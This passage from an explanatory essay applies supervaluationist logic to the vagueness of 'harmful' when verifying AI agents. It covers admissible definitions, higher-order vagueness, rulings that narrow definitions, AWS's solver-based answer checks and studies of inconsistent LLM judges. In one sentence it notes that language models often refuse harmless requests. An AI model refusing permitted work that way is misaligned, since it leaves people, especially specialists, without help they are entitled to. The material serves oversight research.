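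That promise requires a common scale for injury and confinement, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome. If the engineers count each point of injury three times, the alarm's worst shortfall rises to 6, and locking the door wins because its worst shortfall is only 5. This partly defeats the purpose of the method, because the result again depends on a number somebody chose.

The fairness criteria, at least, are all measured in percentages. The tool in the example has equal precision in both groups, but its false-positive rates differ by 15 percentage points. If those rates were 15% and 7%, with the same miss rates, precision would be about 84% in one group and 74% in the other, and the largest gap would be 10 points. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a method can come very close to meeting all three of their conditions only if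 base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Allowing a small tolerance therefore doesn't rescue the requirement when the groups differ a lot.

The engineers could **restrict when the system operates** by deploying the agent only during the day, when a carer is there to go out with the client and the agent never has to choose between locking the door and leaving it open. Of the four remedies, only this one keeps agreement among all the definitions, but the certificate doesn't cover the night.

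Restriction seems the best remedy to try first, provided somebody else can handle what the system leaves out. It may sacrifice little usefulness in general use if borderline cases are rare there, but judging by the refusal figures, specialists would probably lose a great deal. It can also exclude the people who most need help. A medical agent that accepts only patients who will not get worse avoids the temporal account's dilemma by turning away the seriously ill, and a risk tool restricted to groups with equal base rates may leave one group without the tool. The engineers also have to verify the handover, because switching the agent off could itself harm the client, for example if the carer goes home early while the client is putting on her coat.

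## Does the edge of the admissible set bring the sharp line back?

Supervaluationist verification is meant to avoid drawing an arbitrary line between harmful and harmless, but a fixed admissible set draws two lines. If the thresholds run from 3 to 7, one line separates severity 2 (clearly harmless) from 3 (borderline), and the other separates 6 (borderline) from 7 (clearly harmful). The meaning of "harmful" doesn't seem to determine these two lines any more than it determines a single threshold.

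The lines also affect verdicts. System A, whose worst outcome has severity 2, is verified. If the engineers add *t* = 2, A fails under that definition and becomes indeterminate, although A hasn't changed. Adding categories between "clearly harmless" and "borderline" wouldn't help, because any finite number of them only moves the sharp line, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

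Twilight is a borderline case between day and night, but it is also unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about which cases are borderline, and so about which definitions are admissible. "Harmful" seems to be vague in this way too. A lukewarm supper is harmless, but people might hesitate over whether a cold one is clearly harmless or only borderline.

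Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that the idea comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. Sceptics also point out that people never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the repetition is confusing, as it is when "know" is repeated, not because it is meaningless. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, accepts higher-order vagueness but considers the only argument he knows of for it to be circular, because it relies on a proof that already assumes some words are higher-order vague.

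Engineers have to decide whether *t* = 2 belongs in the set before this dispute is settled. Even if Wright is correct, they still have to make that decision, and reasonable people may disagree about it.

### The "definitely" operator

Supervaluationists use an operator, "definitely", to discuss the problem. In its simplest version, "definitely φ" is true if φ is true under every admissible definition, and false otherwise. Severity 6 is harmful under thresholds 3 to 6 but not under 7, so "severity 6 is definitely harmful" is false whichever threshold we use. On this version, "definitely harmful" applies to severities of 7 or more and to nothing else, so it has no borderline cases.

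*Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) describes a similar operator from computer science, using the example of a robot that tastes coffee. The objective state is the number of grains of sugar, and the robot's subjective state can include its cut-off for calling coffee sweet. "The coffee is sweet" is definitely true if the objective state makes it true whatever the subjective state is. "Definitely definitely sweet" means the same as "definitely sweet", so this operator also leaves no room for coffee that is borderline definitely sweet.

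To allow for such cases, supervaluationists can give each definition its own list of admissible definitions, called the definitions *accessible* from it. "Definitely φ" is then true under a definition if φ is true under every definition accessible from it. Suppose the definitions accessible from a threshold are the threshold itself and its immediate neighbours in the range from 3 to 7. For example, the thresholds accessible from 5 are 4, 5 and 6.

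| Severity 6 is | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | true | true | true | true | false |
| definitely harmful | true | true | true | false | false |
| definitely definitely harmful | true | true | false | false | false |
| the same with three "definitely"s | true | false | false | false | false |
| the same with four "definitely"s | false | false | false | false | false |

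Severity 6 is now a borderline case of "definitely harmful". Each extra "definitely" sets a higher standard. *Tolerance and higher-order vagueness* (2017) similarly treats "definitely" as an intensifier that shifts a predicate along a scale.

But the sharp line returns in the last row. With four "definitely"s, the claim is false of severity 6 under every threshold, while it is true of severity 7 under every threshold, however many "definitely"s we add. Varzi reports a general version of this argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Let "definitely\*" mean "definitely, and definitely definitely, and so on without end". Whatever is definitely\* true is also definitely\* definitely\* true, so "definitely\*" seems to mark a sharp boundary. In the example, this boundary falls between 6 and 7, where the fixed set put it.

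Williamson also describes a way out. Perhaps "definitely\*" is vague, but we can't use it to express its own vagueness, just as we can't measure a cloud by saying that it is as long as itself. We would then need a second operator to express that vagueness, a third to express the vagueness of the second, and so on.

### Fara's argument

Fara (2003) raises a different problem in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*. If harm shades off gradually, no small step should take us from a definite harm to something definitely not a harm. This is a gap principle. If "definitely harmful" also shades off gradually, it needs its own gap principle, and so does "definitely definitely harmful".

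These principles conflict with another rule that supervaluationists usually accept, that we may infer "definitely φ" from φ. Applied to the severity scale, the argument runs as follows:

1. Severity 2 is not harmful, so it is definitely not harmful.
2. By the gap principle for "harmful", severity 3 is therefore not definitely harmful. By the inference rule, it is definitely not definitely harmful.
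3. By the gap principle for "definitely harmful", severity 4 is therefore not definitely definitely harmful.
4. Three more rounds take us through severities 5 and 6 to the conclusion that severity 7 is not harmful with five "definitely"s in front.
5. But severity 7 is harmful, so by using the inference rule five times we can put five "definitely"s in front. This contradicts step 4.

One point of severity is a coarse step, but a finer scale only adds more steps to the argument. A supervaluationist has to give up either some of the gap principles or the rule for inferring "definitely φ" from φ.

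### Replies to the arguments

Rosanna Keefe, whose reply Varzi discusses, says that "admissible definition" is itself vague. If it is borderline whether *t* = 2 is admissible, it is borderline whether system A is verified. We describe the vagueness of "admissible" in a metalanguage, the language in which we talk about definitions, and treat that language as vague too.

Varzi once favoured this reply but now has doubts. "Definitely harmful" presumably has borderline cases because "harmful" is vague, but on Keefe's account they come from our talk about definitions. Varzi also repeats Brian Weatherson's question. If uncertainty about the right set can explain the higher levels of vagueness, why not drop the set and explain the first level by uncertainty about the right single definition?

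Fine's later account, from 2020, gives up borderline cases in the usual sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares borderline status on this account to the bubble in a spirit level, which has to be somewhere but has no fixed place. If someone goes through the severities one by one and asks whether each is harmful, we must suspend judgment at some point, but there is no particular severity at which we must do so.

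Fine's later account would remove the edge of the admissible set by removing the set. Fine now rejects the conjunction "severity 0 is harmful or not, and severity 1 is harmful or not, and so on", because it implies a sharp cut-off somewhere. Every sharp definition makes that conjunction true, so a checker built on sharp definitions can't adopt this account. Williamson objects that the account's logic rejects even more innocent inferences than intuitionism, a well-known rival to classical logic.

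Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, answer Fara by rejecting the gap principles without calling them false. Calling the first one false would mean saying that there is a sharp jump from definitely harmful to definitely harmless. They say only that nobody may assert such a jump between any two particular neighbours on the scale. This claim is weaker than the general principle, and Fara's contradiction doesn't follow from it.

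None of these replies gives the engineers an exact boundary for the admissible set to program. A solver needs an exact formula for admissibility, even if the English word is vague.

### Checking a series of wider sets

Keefe's reply suggests a useful test. If "admissible" is vague, it has several sharp readings, and each reading gives a different set of definitions. The engineers can compute the verdict for a series of these sets, each wider than the last, and report how far the set can grow before the system loses its "verified" verdict.

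Labels are one way to order the series. Suppose 100 people label each severity harmless or harmful. All of them call severity 0 harmless, 99 call severity 1 harmless, and 93 call severity 2 harmless. At the other end, 94 call severity 7 harmful, 98 call severity 8 harmful, and all of them call severities 9 and 10 harmful. At severities 3 to 6, fewer than 90 agree on either label. The engineers treat a case as clear if enough people agree on its label, and they raise the required level of agreement step by step. The table adds system E, whose worst outcome has severity 1.

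| Agreement required for a clear case | Admissible thresholds | E (worst 1) | A (worst 2) | B (worst 5) | C (worst 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 to 7 | verified | verified | indeterminate | refuted |
| 95% | 2 to 8 | verified | indeterminate | indeterminate | refuted |
| 100% | 1 to 9 | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |

A and E have the same verdict on the original set, but A loses it at the first step and E at the second. A "refuted" verdict can be fragile too. C keeps that verdict until the set includes *t* = 9, which fits the labels of only two people in the survey, since the other 98 call severity 8 harmful.

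A system that has lost "verified" can't regain it when the set of definitions widens, so the engineers can find where the verdict changes in a long series of widening sets by repeatedly halving the series. They should keep the penumbral constraints fixed throughout, so that the system never loses "verified" because of a definition nobody could hold.

When definitions differ in more than a threshold, engineers can widen the set in several ways. An agent with a bathroom camera may pass however far they widen the range of injury thresholds, but fail as soon as they add a definition that counts loss of privacy as a harm. A single number for how far the set can grow would not show this. The certificate should therefore describe the first definition that changes the verdict. For A, that definition counts a lukewarm supper as a harm, and most clients can judge for themselves whether to worry about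 it.

The series shows how sensitive a verdict is to the edge of the set, but it also has sharp edges, because someone chose the labellers, the levels of agreement and the order in which definitions enter. A buyer who accepts only systems that survive at least one step draws a sharp line between E and A. Combining all the sets into one doesn't remove the edge either, because the widest set then becomes the fixed set.

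Engineers still have to draw a line somewhere, but these lines seem less troubling than a single threshold for harm because engineers can put them where few people would dispute them. A threshold of 6 clears system B, although many reasonable people would call a severity of 5 harmful. The edge between 2 and 3 clears system A, and seven people in 100 would disagree, which the certificate can state.

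### Global and local validity

The word "definitely" also affects which proofs are valid. Varzi distinguishes seven ways to define a valid argument in a vague language, and two of them matter most here:

- An argument is *globally valid* if, whenever its premises are true under every admissible definition, so is its conclusion.
- An argument is *locally valid* if, under each admissible definition taken separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are.

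The two standards agree on arguments that have one conclusion and don't use "definitely". They disagree on the argument "this outcome is harmful, so it is definitely harmful". In the table, the outcome has severity 5, and "definitely" has its simplest meaning, true under every admissible definition.

| | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is harmful | true | true | true | false | false |
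| It is definitely harmful | false | false | false | false | false |
| It is not definitely harmful | true | true | true | true | true |
| It is not harmful | false | false | false | true | true |

The argument is not locally valid, since at *t* = 3 the premise is true and the conclusion is false. But it is globally valid, because an outcome that is harmful under every definition is definitely harmful by the meaning of "definitely". Severity 5 is not a counterexample to global validity, because the premise isn't true under every definition.

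The contrapositive, "this outcome is not definitely harmful, so it is not harmful", would make every borderline outcome harmless. It fails even on the global standard, because at severity 5 the premise is true under all five thresholds but the conclusion is true under only two. So "harmful" globally entails "definitely harmful", but "not definitely harmful" doesn't globally entail "not harmful".

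Other familiar rules also fail on the global standard. Roberts gives an example of proof by cases in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*. If Mark is bald, we can infer that he is definitely bald, and if he isn't, that he is definitely not bald. Mark is either bald or not, so it seems to follow that he is definitely one or the other, even if he is a borderline case. By the same reasoning, an engineer could wrongly conclude that every system is either verified or refuted, with no indeterminate verdicts.

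### Assuming that one component is safe

Engineers often verify a large system by assuming that one component is safe and proving from this that another is safe. This works as long as the proof doesn't use the operator "definitely", because the reasoning then holds under each definition separately. But "verified" means "definitely meets the requirement", so any safety rule that mentions verified components uses this operator.

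Suppose the home-care agent has a kitchen unit and a scheduler. The scheduler's safety rule is that it may let a unit run without a carer present only if the unit is definitely never harmful. The scheduler always lets the kitchen unit run without a carer. An engineer assumes that the kitchen unit is never harmful, and infers that it is definitely never harmful, so the scheduler obeys its rule. The engineer concludes that if the kitchen unit is never harmful, the scheduler is safe.

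The last step is a mistake. Suppose the kitchen unit's worst outcome has severity 4.

| | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen unit is never harmful | false | false | true | true | true |
| The kitchen unit is definitely never harmful | false | false | false | false | false |
| The scheduler obeys its rule | false | false | false | false | false |
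| If the kitchen unit is never harmful, the scheduler obeys its rule | true | true | false | false | false |

The argument from the assumption to the conclusion is globally valid, because if the kitchen unit had been verified, the scheduler would obey its rule. But the engineer's "if" statement fails at thresholds 5, 6 and 7. A client who draws the line at 5 would correctly think the kitchen unit is harmless but wrongly conclude from the engineer's statement that the scheduler is safe too.

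The mistake can also lead someone to blame the wrong component. Suppose a tester finds that the scheduler breaks its rule under every definition. The tester then reverses the engineer's argument and concludes that the kitchen unit is harmful under every definition, and so refuted, when it is only indeterminate.

### Repairing the proofs

Keefe's remedy is to add "definitely" when turning an assumption into an "if" statement. The engineer could then conclude only that if the kitchen unit is *definitely* never harmful, the scheduler obeys its rule, and that statement is true under all five thresholds. But Varzi objects that if the revised rules replace the ordinary ones completely, they are too weak to prove even "if *p*, then *p*". He also objects that they are too strong, because they let us prove that whatever is definitely so is definitely definitely so, which rules out the higher-order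 vagueness that Keefe wants to allow.

Incurvati and Schlöder keep the ordinary rules but restrict when we can use them. An engineer who assumes A and derives B may conclude "if A, then B" only if the derivation never moves from φ to "definitely φ". The same restriction applies to proof by cases, proof by contradiction and contraposition. The restriction works because the remaining steps preserve truth under each definition separately. It blocks the last step of the engineer's argument about the scheduler. The engineer can still verify the kitchen unit first, infer that it is definitely never harmful, and conclude that the scheduler is safe, because this proof makes no temporary assumption.

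With the simplest meaning of "definitely", Incurvati and Schlöder's system proves exactly what is globally valid. To allow for higher-order vagueness, they remove a further rule, which weakens the logic of "definitely". From "this is definitely red and definitely tall" we can still infer "this is definitely red and tall", but we can no longer prove the corresponding "if" statement. Engineers who have fixed their admissible set don't need this weaker system, because "definitely" has an exact meaning relative to that set. They would need it only to reason about the set's unclear edge.

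Varzi prefers to use local validity, on which all the classical rules hold, and to express global claims by adding "definitely" to them. On his analysis, φ globally entails ψ exactly when "definitely φ" locally entails "definitely ψ", with "definitely" in its simplest sense. Incurvati and Schlöder object to giving up the inference from φ to "definitely φ", which they consider central to what "definitely" means.

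Varzi's approach seems easier to use for verification, because a model checker already works with one definition at a time. The engineer reasons about an arbitrary admissible definition *d* and replaces "definitely" with "under every definition in *D*". The faulty step in the scheduler proof then becomes "the kitchen unit is never harmful under *d*, so it is never harmful under every definition in *D*", which nobody is likely to accept.

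## What should be done when the verdict is indeterminate?

System B's worst outcome has a severity of 5, which is harmful under some admissible thresholds and not under others. This indeterminate verdict doesn't settle whether anyone should switch B on, so its designers need a policy for indeterminate cases, preferably one they adopted before they saw B's results.

### Four policies

| Policy | What happens to B | Error it risks | Who has the burden of proof |
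|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | B stays off, or loses the actions that can reach severity 3 or more | Clients lose a useful agent that some reasonable definitions clear | The developer, who must show that B passes under every definition |
| Permit | B goes into service | Clients suffer outcomes they can reasonably call harm | The objector, who must show that B fails under every definition |
| Refer | A person decides | Like cases get different answers | Neither side at the start, but the reviewer must give reasons |
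| Issue a ruling | "*t* is at least 6" verifies B, and "*t* is at most 5" refutes it | One bad decision spreads to every later case | Whoever proposes the ruling |

Withholding seems the right default when an outcome would be hard to undo. But it treats B exactly like C, the agent that can break someone's hip, and it carries its own risk, since a client without an agent may get no lunch at all. Language models often refuse harmless requests, which suggests that specialists who work near the border of harm would lose the most.

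Permitting B means accepting any system that passes under at least one definition. A developer who needs a "verified" verdict wants few admissible definitions, but if "indeterminate" is good enough, the developer of C wants many. If the engineers admit *t* = 9, C becomes indeterminate and goes into service. Including doubtful definitions is therefore cautious only if indeterminate systems stay off by default. A milder policy is to tell the client what B can do and let her choose, but this doesn't help a client with advanced dementia or a visitor who never agreed to anything.

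A reviewer can consider factors the definitions leave out, such as how badly the client needs the agent and whether a carer is nearby. But a reviewer who privately draws the line at 6 is using a single threshold again, and another who draws it at 5 will reject an agent identical to one the first approved. Reviewers should at least record the outcome they considered, their decision and their reasons, so that others can notice conflicting decisions.

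### How a ruling narrows the set

A ruling classifies a borderline outcome, and the engineers then drop every definition that disagrees with it. If the ruling is that severity 5 isn't harmful, only thresholds 6 and 7 remain, and B is verified because it passes under both. If the ruling is that severity 5 is harmful, thresholds 3, 4 and 5 remain, and B fails under all of them. Some rulings don't settle B's case. If the ruling is that severity 3 isn't harmful, thresholds 4 to 7 remain, and B is still indeterminate.

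Because of monotonicity, a ruling also affects other systems. If severity 5 isn't harmful, neither are 3 and 4, so agents whose worst outcome is a 3 or 4 are verified too. Only agents whose worst outcome is a 6 remain indeterminate.

*Reasoning with Slippery Predicates* (2008) gives a similar account of ordinary conversation. Competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way, but they add their verdicts to a running record that must respect penumbral connections. Courts keep a more permanent record, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) sets out John Horty's account of precedent, in which a decision ranks the reasons on each side. If a court has ranked a vehicle's danger and speed above its recreational value, a later court must rank them the same way for a motorised scooter that presents the same danger. As decisions accumulate, fewer cases remain that a court may decide either way.

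Enough rulings will leave only one definition. If severity 5 isn't harmful and a later ruling establishes that severity 6 isn't either, only *t* = 7 remains, and the engineers are back to a single threshold. A threshold reached through public decisions about particular outcomes is better than one the developer picked, provided the developer didn't also control the rulings. A certificate for B should therefore name the ruling it depends on, so a client who draws the line at 4 can see why B passed.

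### Keeping the rulings consistent

Suppose one committee rules that severity 5 isn't harmful, and another, unaware of this, rules that severity 4 is. Each ruling is compatible with the original set of definitions, but together they require *t* to be at least 6 and at most 4. No definition meets both requirements, so every system counts as both verified and refuted.

Comparing rulings two at a time can miss a conflict. Recall the agent with a bathroom camera and a door lock, and the three definitions that count only injury, injury and confinement, or injury and loss of privacy. Three reviewers rule as follows:

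- The lock isn't harmful.
- The camera isn't harmful.
- An agent with both is harmful.

Any two of these rulings leave one admissible definition, but no definition satisfies all three. The engineers should therefore have the solver check the whole list of rulings and the penumbral constraints for consistency before they accept a new ruling.

Legal theorists impose the same condition. In *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a new decision respects precedent only if the collection of cases is still consistent after the court adds it. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that in a standard model, inconsistent precedents can't force a decision in any new case. Its remedy uses the dates of the decisions and the hierarchy of courts, so that later courts can discard a decision that ignored a higher court's precedent. Engineers could let a senior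 committee's ruling override a junior committee's. Withdrawing a ruling restores the definitions it had excluded, so they would have to recheck every certificate that relied on that ruling.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The nearest working practice is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. Language models translate the policy into logical rules, which the company's experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into premises and claims, and a solver tests the claims against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven results:

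| Result | Meaning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | Serve the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | Block or rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on missing conditions | Rewrite it, ask the user, or serve it with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules | Check the input, then the policy |
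| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | Describe the variables better, or ask the user |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the system's capacity | Shorten the input or simplify the policy |
| No translations | Some or all of the input doesn't fit the policy's vocabulary | Add variables, or filter out irrelevant content |

"Satisfiable" has the same logical form as "indeterminate". In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can afford to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds one scenario where she pays partly with discounted credits, for a total of $35.34, and another where she uses no credits, for a total of $35.75. This result depends on a missing fact about how she pays, whereas B's result depends on the meaning of a word.

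Engineers could probably use the same method for harm by leaving the threshold *t* open. They would write one rule that *t* is between 3 and 7, and another that an outcome is harmful exactly when its severity is at least *t*. The result for the claim "an outcome of severity 5 isn't harmful" would then be "satisfiable", with one threshold that makes the claim true and one that makes it false. A "too complex" result is more like a solver timeout, and engineers can't learn from it whether the definitions disagree.

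*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports a soundness above 99%. A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains that three language models each translate the exchange, and the solver calculates what share of the translations support each claim. By default all three must agree, or the result is "translation ambiguous".

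An and colleagues tested this on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The checker wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them. Its soundness, the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, was therefore 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the checker approved, which was only 14.9%. With a single translation, soundness was 98.4% and recall was 28.0%.

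Translations can disagree because of a mistake rather than vagueness, for example if one model fails to convert "2 years" into 24 months. Models can also agree where the meaning is vague. If all three translate "harmful" as "causes physical injury", the confidence score is 100%, even though other reasonable definitions exist. So disagreement is a reason to examine the wording, but agreement doesn't show that only one definition is admissible.

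Some disagreements need a ruling, as when an airline's policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualified. In a small test, An and colleagues found that having people revise the formal policy, partly by settling such questions, raised recall from 25% to 45.5%.

### How far judges disagree about written rules

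Developers also use language models to judge whether another model's behaviour complies with written rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five such judges 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

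He and his colleagues then had a language model rewrite five of the most disputed rules. To test the rewrites, they asked one judge model to apply each rule under 12 strategies of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all 12 strategies give the same answer and 1 if they split evenly between yes and no. On 5,000 new conversations, average entropy ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 for the original rules and was below 0.1 for every rewritten rule.

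Part of the improvement may come from changing what the rules require. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision forbids it to "promote or condone" torture. A soup recipe clearly obeys the revision but does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial shift in meaning. But this revision removes a reading on which silence breaks the rule, so someone with authority over the rule should approve it, as with any other ruling.

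*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a system of rulings at Cisco. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to a gap in the definition and drafts an amendment, which a person accepts or rejects. The system also looks for contradictions between definitions. The definition of harassment is now more than 300 lines long.

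With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long definitions, the rate for leading models fell below 3 per 1,000, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. People found the long definitions harder to apply. For non-violent crime, three human annotators failed to agree on 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for three language models. These are Berlin and Swanda's measurements of their own method. They show that the models apply the long definitions similarly, which could happen even if the definitions led to bad rulings.

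Language models also judge less consistently as a list of rules grows. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judge models whether a response broke any rule on a list, and then asked about each rule separately. The answers conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with 57 rules. The judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole list. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full list.

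Rewriting the rules removed the conflict in about a fifth of conversations and introduced one in 4%. The successful revisions stated which rules take priority and where exceptions apply. If engineers keep adding rulings to a prompt, an early one may have less effect even though nobody removed it. A solver avoids this because it applies every ruling, however long the list gets.

### Measuring a policy of referral

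Machine learning has a standard way to evaluate a system that sometimes declines to answer. In selective classification, as *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it, a classifier comes with a second function that chooses which cases it will decide. Two numbers describe the result:

- *coverage* = cases decided / all cases
- *selective risk* = errors among the decided cases / cases decided

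A stricter standard for deciding usually lowers both the share of cases decided and the error rate among them. If we count only approvals as decisions, Amazon's checker with one translation decides 344 of the 1,689 cases (20.4%) and gets 7.8% of those wrong. With three matching translations, it decides 179 (10.6%) and gets 5.6% of those wrong.

Coverage is the share of actions that all the definitions classify alike. For the home-care agent with 100 possible actions, it is 70%, because 60 actions are clearly harmless and 10 clearly harmful. Ruling that severity 5 isn't harmful raises coverage to 97%, leaving only the three actions with a worst severity of 6 undecided. Ruling that severity 5 is harmful raises coverage to 79%.

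Selective risk is harder to measure for harm, because a borderline case has no correct answer to compare with the decision. The engineers could ask an independent panel to re-examine the decided cases and count the decisions it would overturn, for example because the admissible set lacked a reasonable definition. If the panel overturned 2 of the original 70 decisions but 8 of the 97 after the ruling, the risk would have risen from 2.9% to 8.2%.

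*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule, under which a classifier decides a case only when it is confident enough, given how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a review, the classifier should refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. The rule makes sense for a doubtful translation but doesn't fit a borderline harm, where the engineers may be certain of every fact and there is still no right answer, so there is no chance of error to estimate.

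### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose a fleet of home-care agents refers 200 borderline cases a day to reviewers who can handle 120. The backlog grows by 80 cases a day and reaches 560 after a week. While a case is in the queue, the agent must either wait or go ahead, so referral becomes in practice a policy of withholding or permitting the action. The engineers should choose in advance which default applies, and it can vary with the stakes. An agent might serve a late lunch while the case is pending but wait for approval before giving a sedative.

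*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that selective classification usually limits referrals by setting a minimum coverage, which is the share of cases the system must decide itself. If the fleet meets 1,000 cases a day and the review team can handle 120, the fleet would have to decide at least 880. An ordinary classifier can do this by accepting less confident answers. For harm, the engineers would have to drop definitions of "harmful" until at most 120 cases a day were borderline, so the size of the review team would determine which definitions count.

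If a language model decides the extra cases, its answers can present one reading of a disputed word as fact and leave out the rival readings, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns. The paper discusses a judge in an animal-cruelty case who asked a language model whether it is harmful to shut a dog in a hot car for more than an hour. A model could more safely sort the queue, for instance by grouping similar cases so that a person can settle them together.

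Rulings reduce the queue fastest, but the size of the reduction depends on the ruling. Ruling that severity 4 isn't harmful settles 140 of the 200 daily cases, and the reviewers can easily handle the remaining 60. Ruling that severity 5 is harmful settles only 60 and leaves 140, still too many for them to review. An overworked team therefore has a reason unrelated to the clients' interests to prefer the lenient ruling, so the people responsible for clearing the queue shouldn't issue the rulings.
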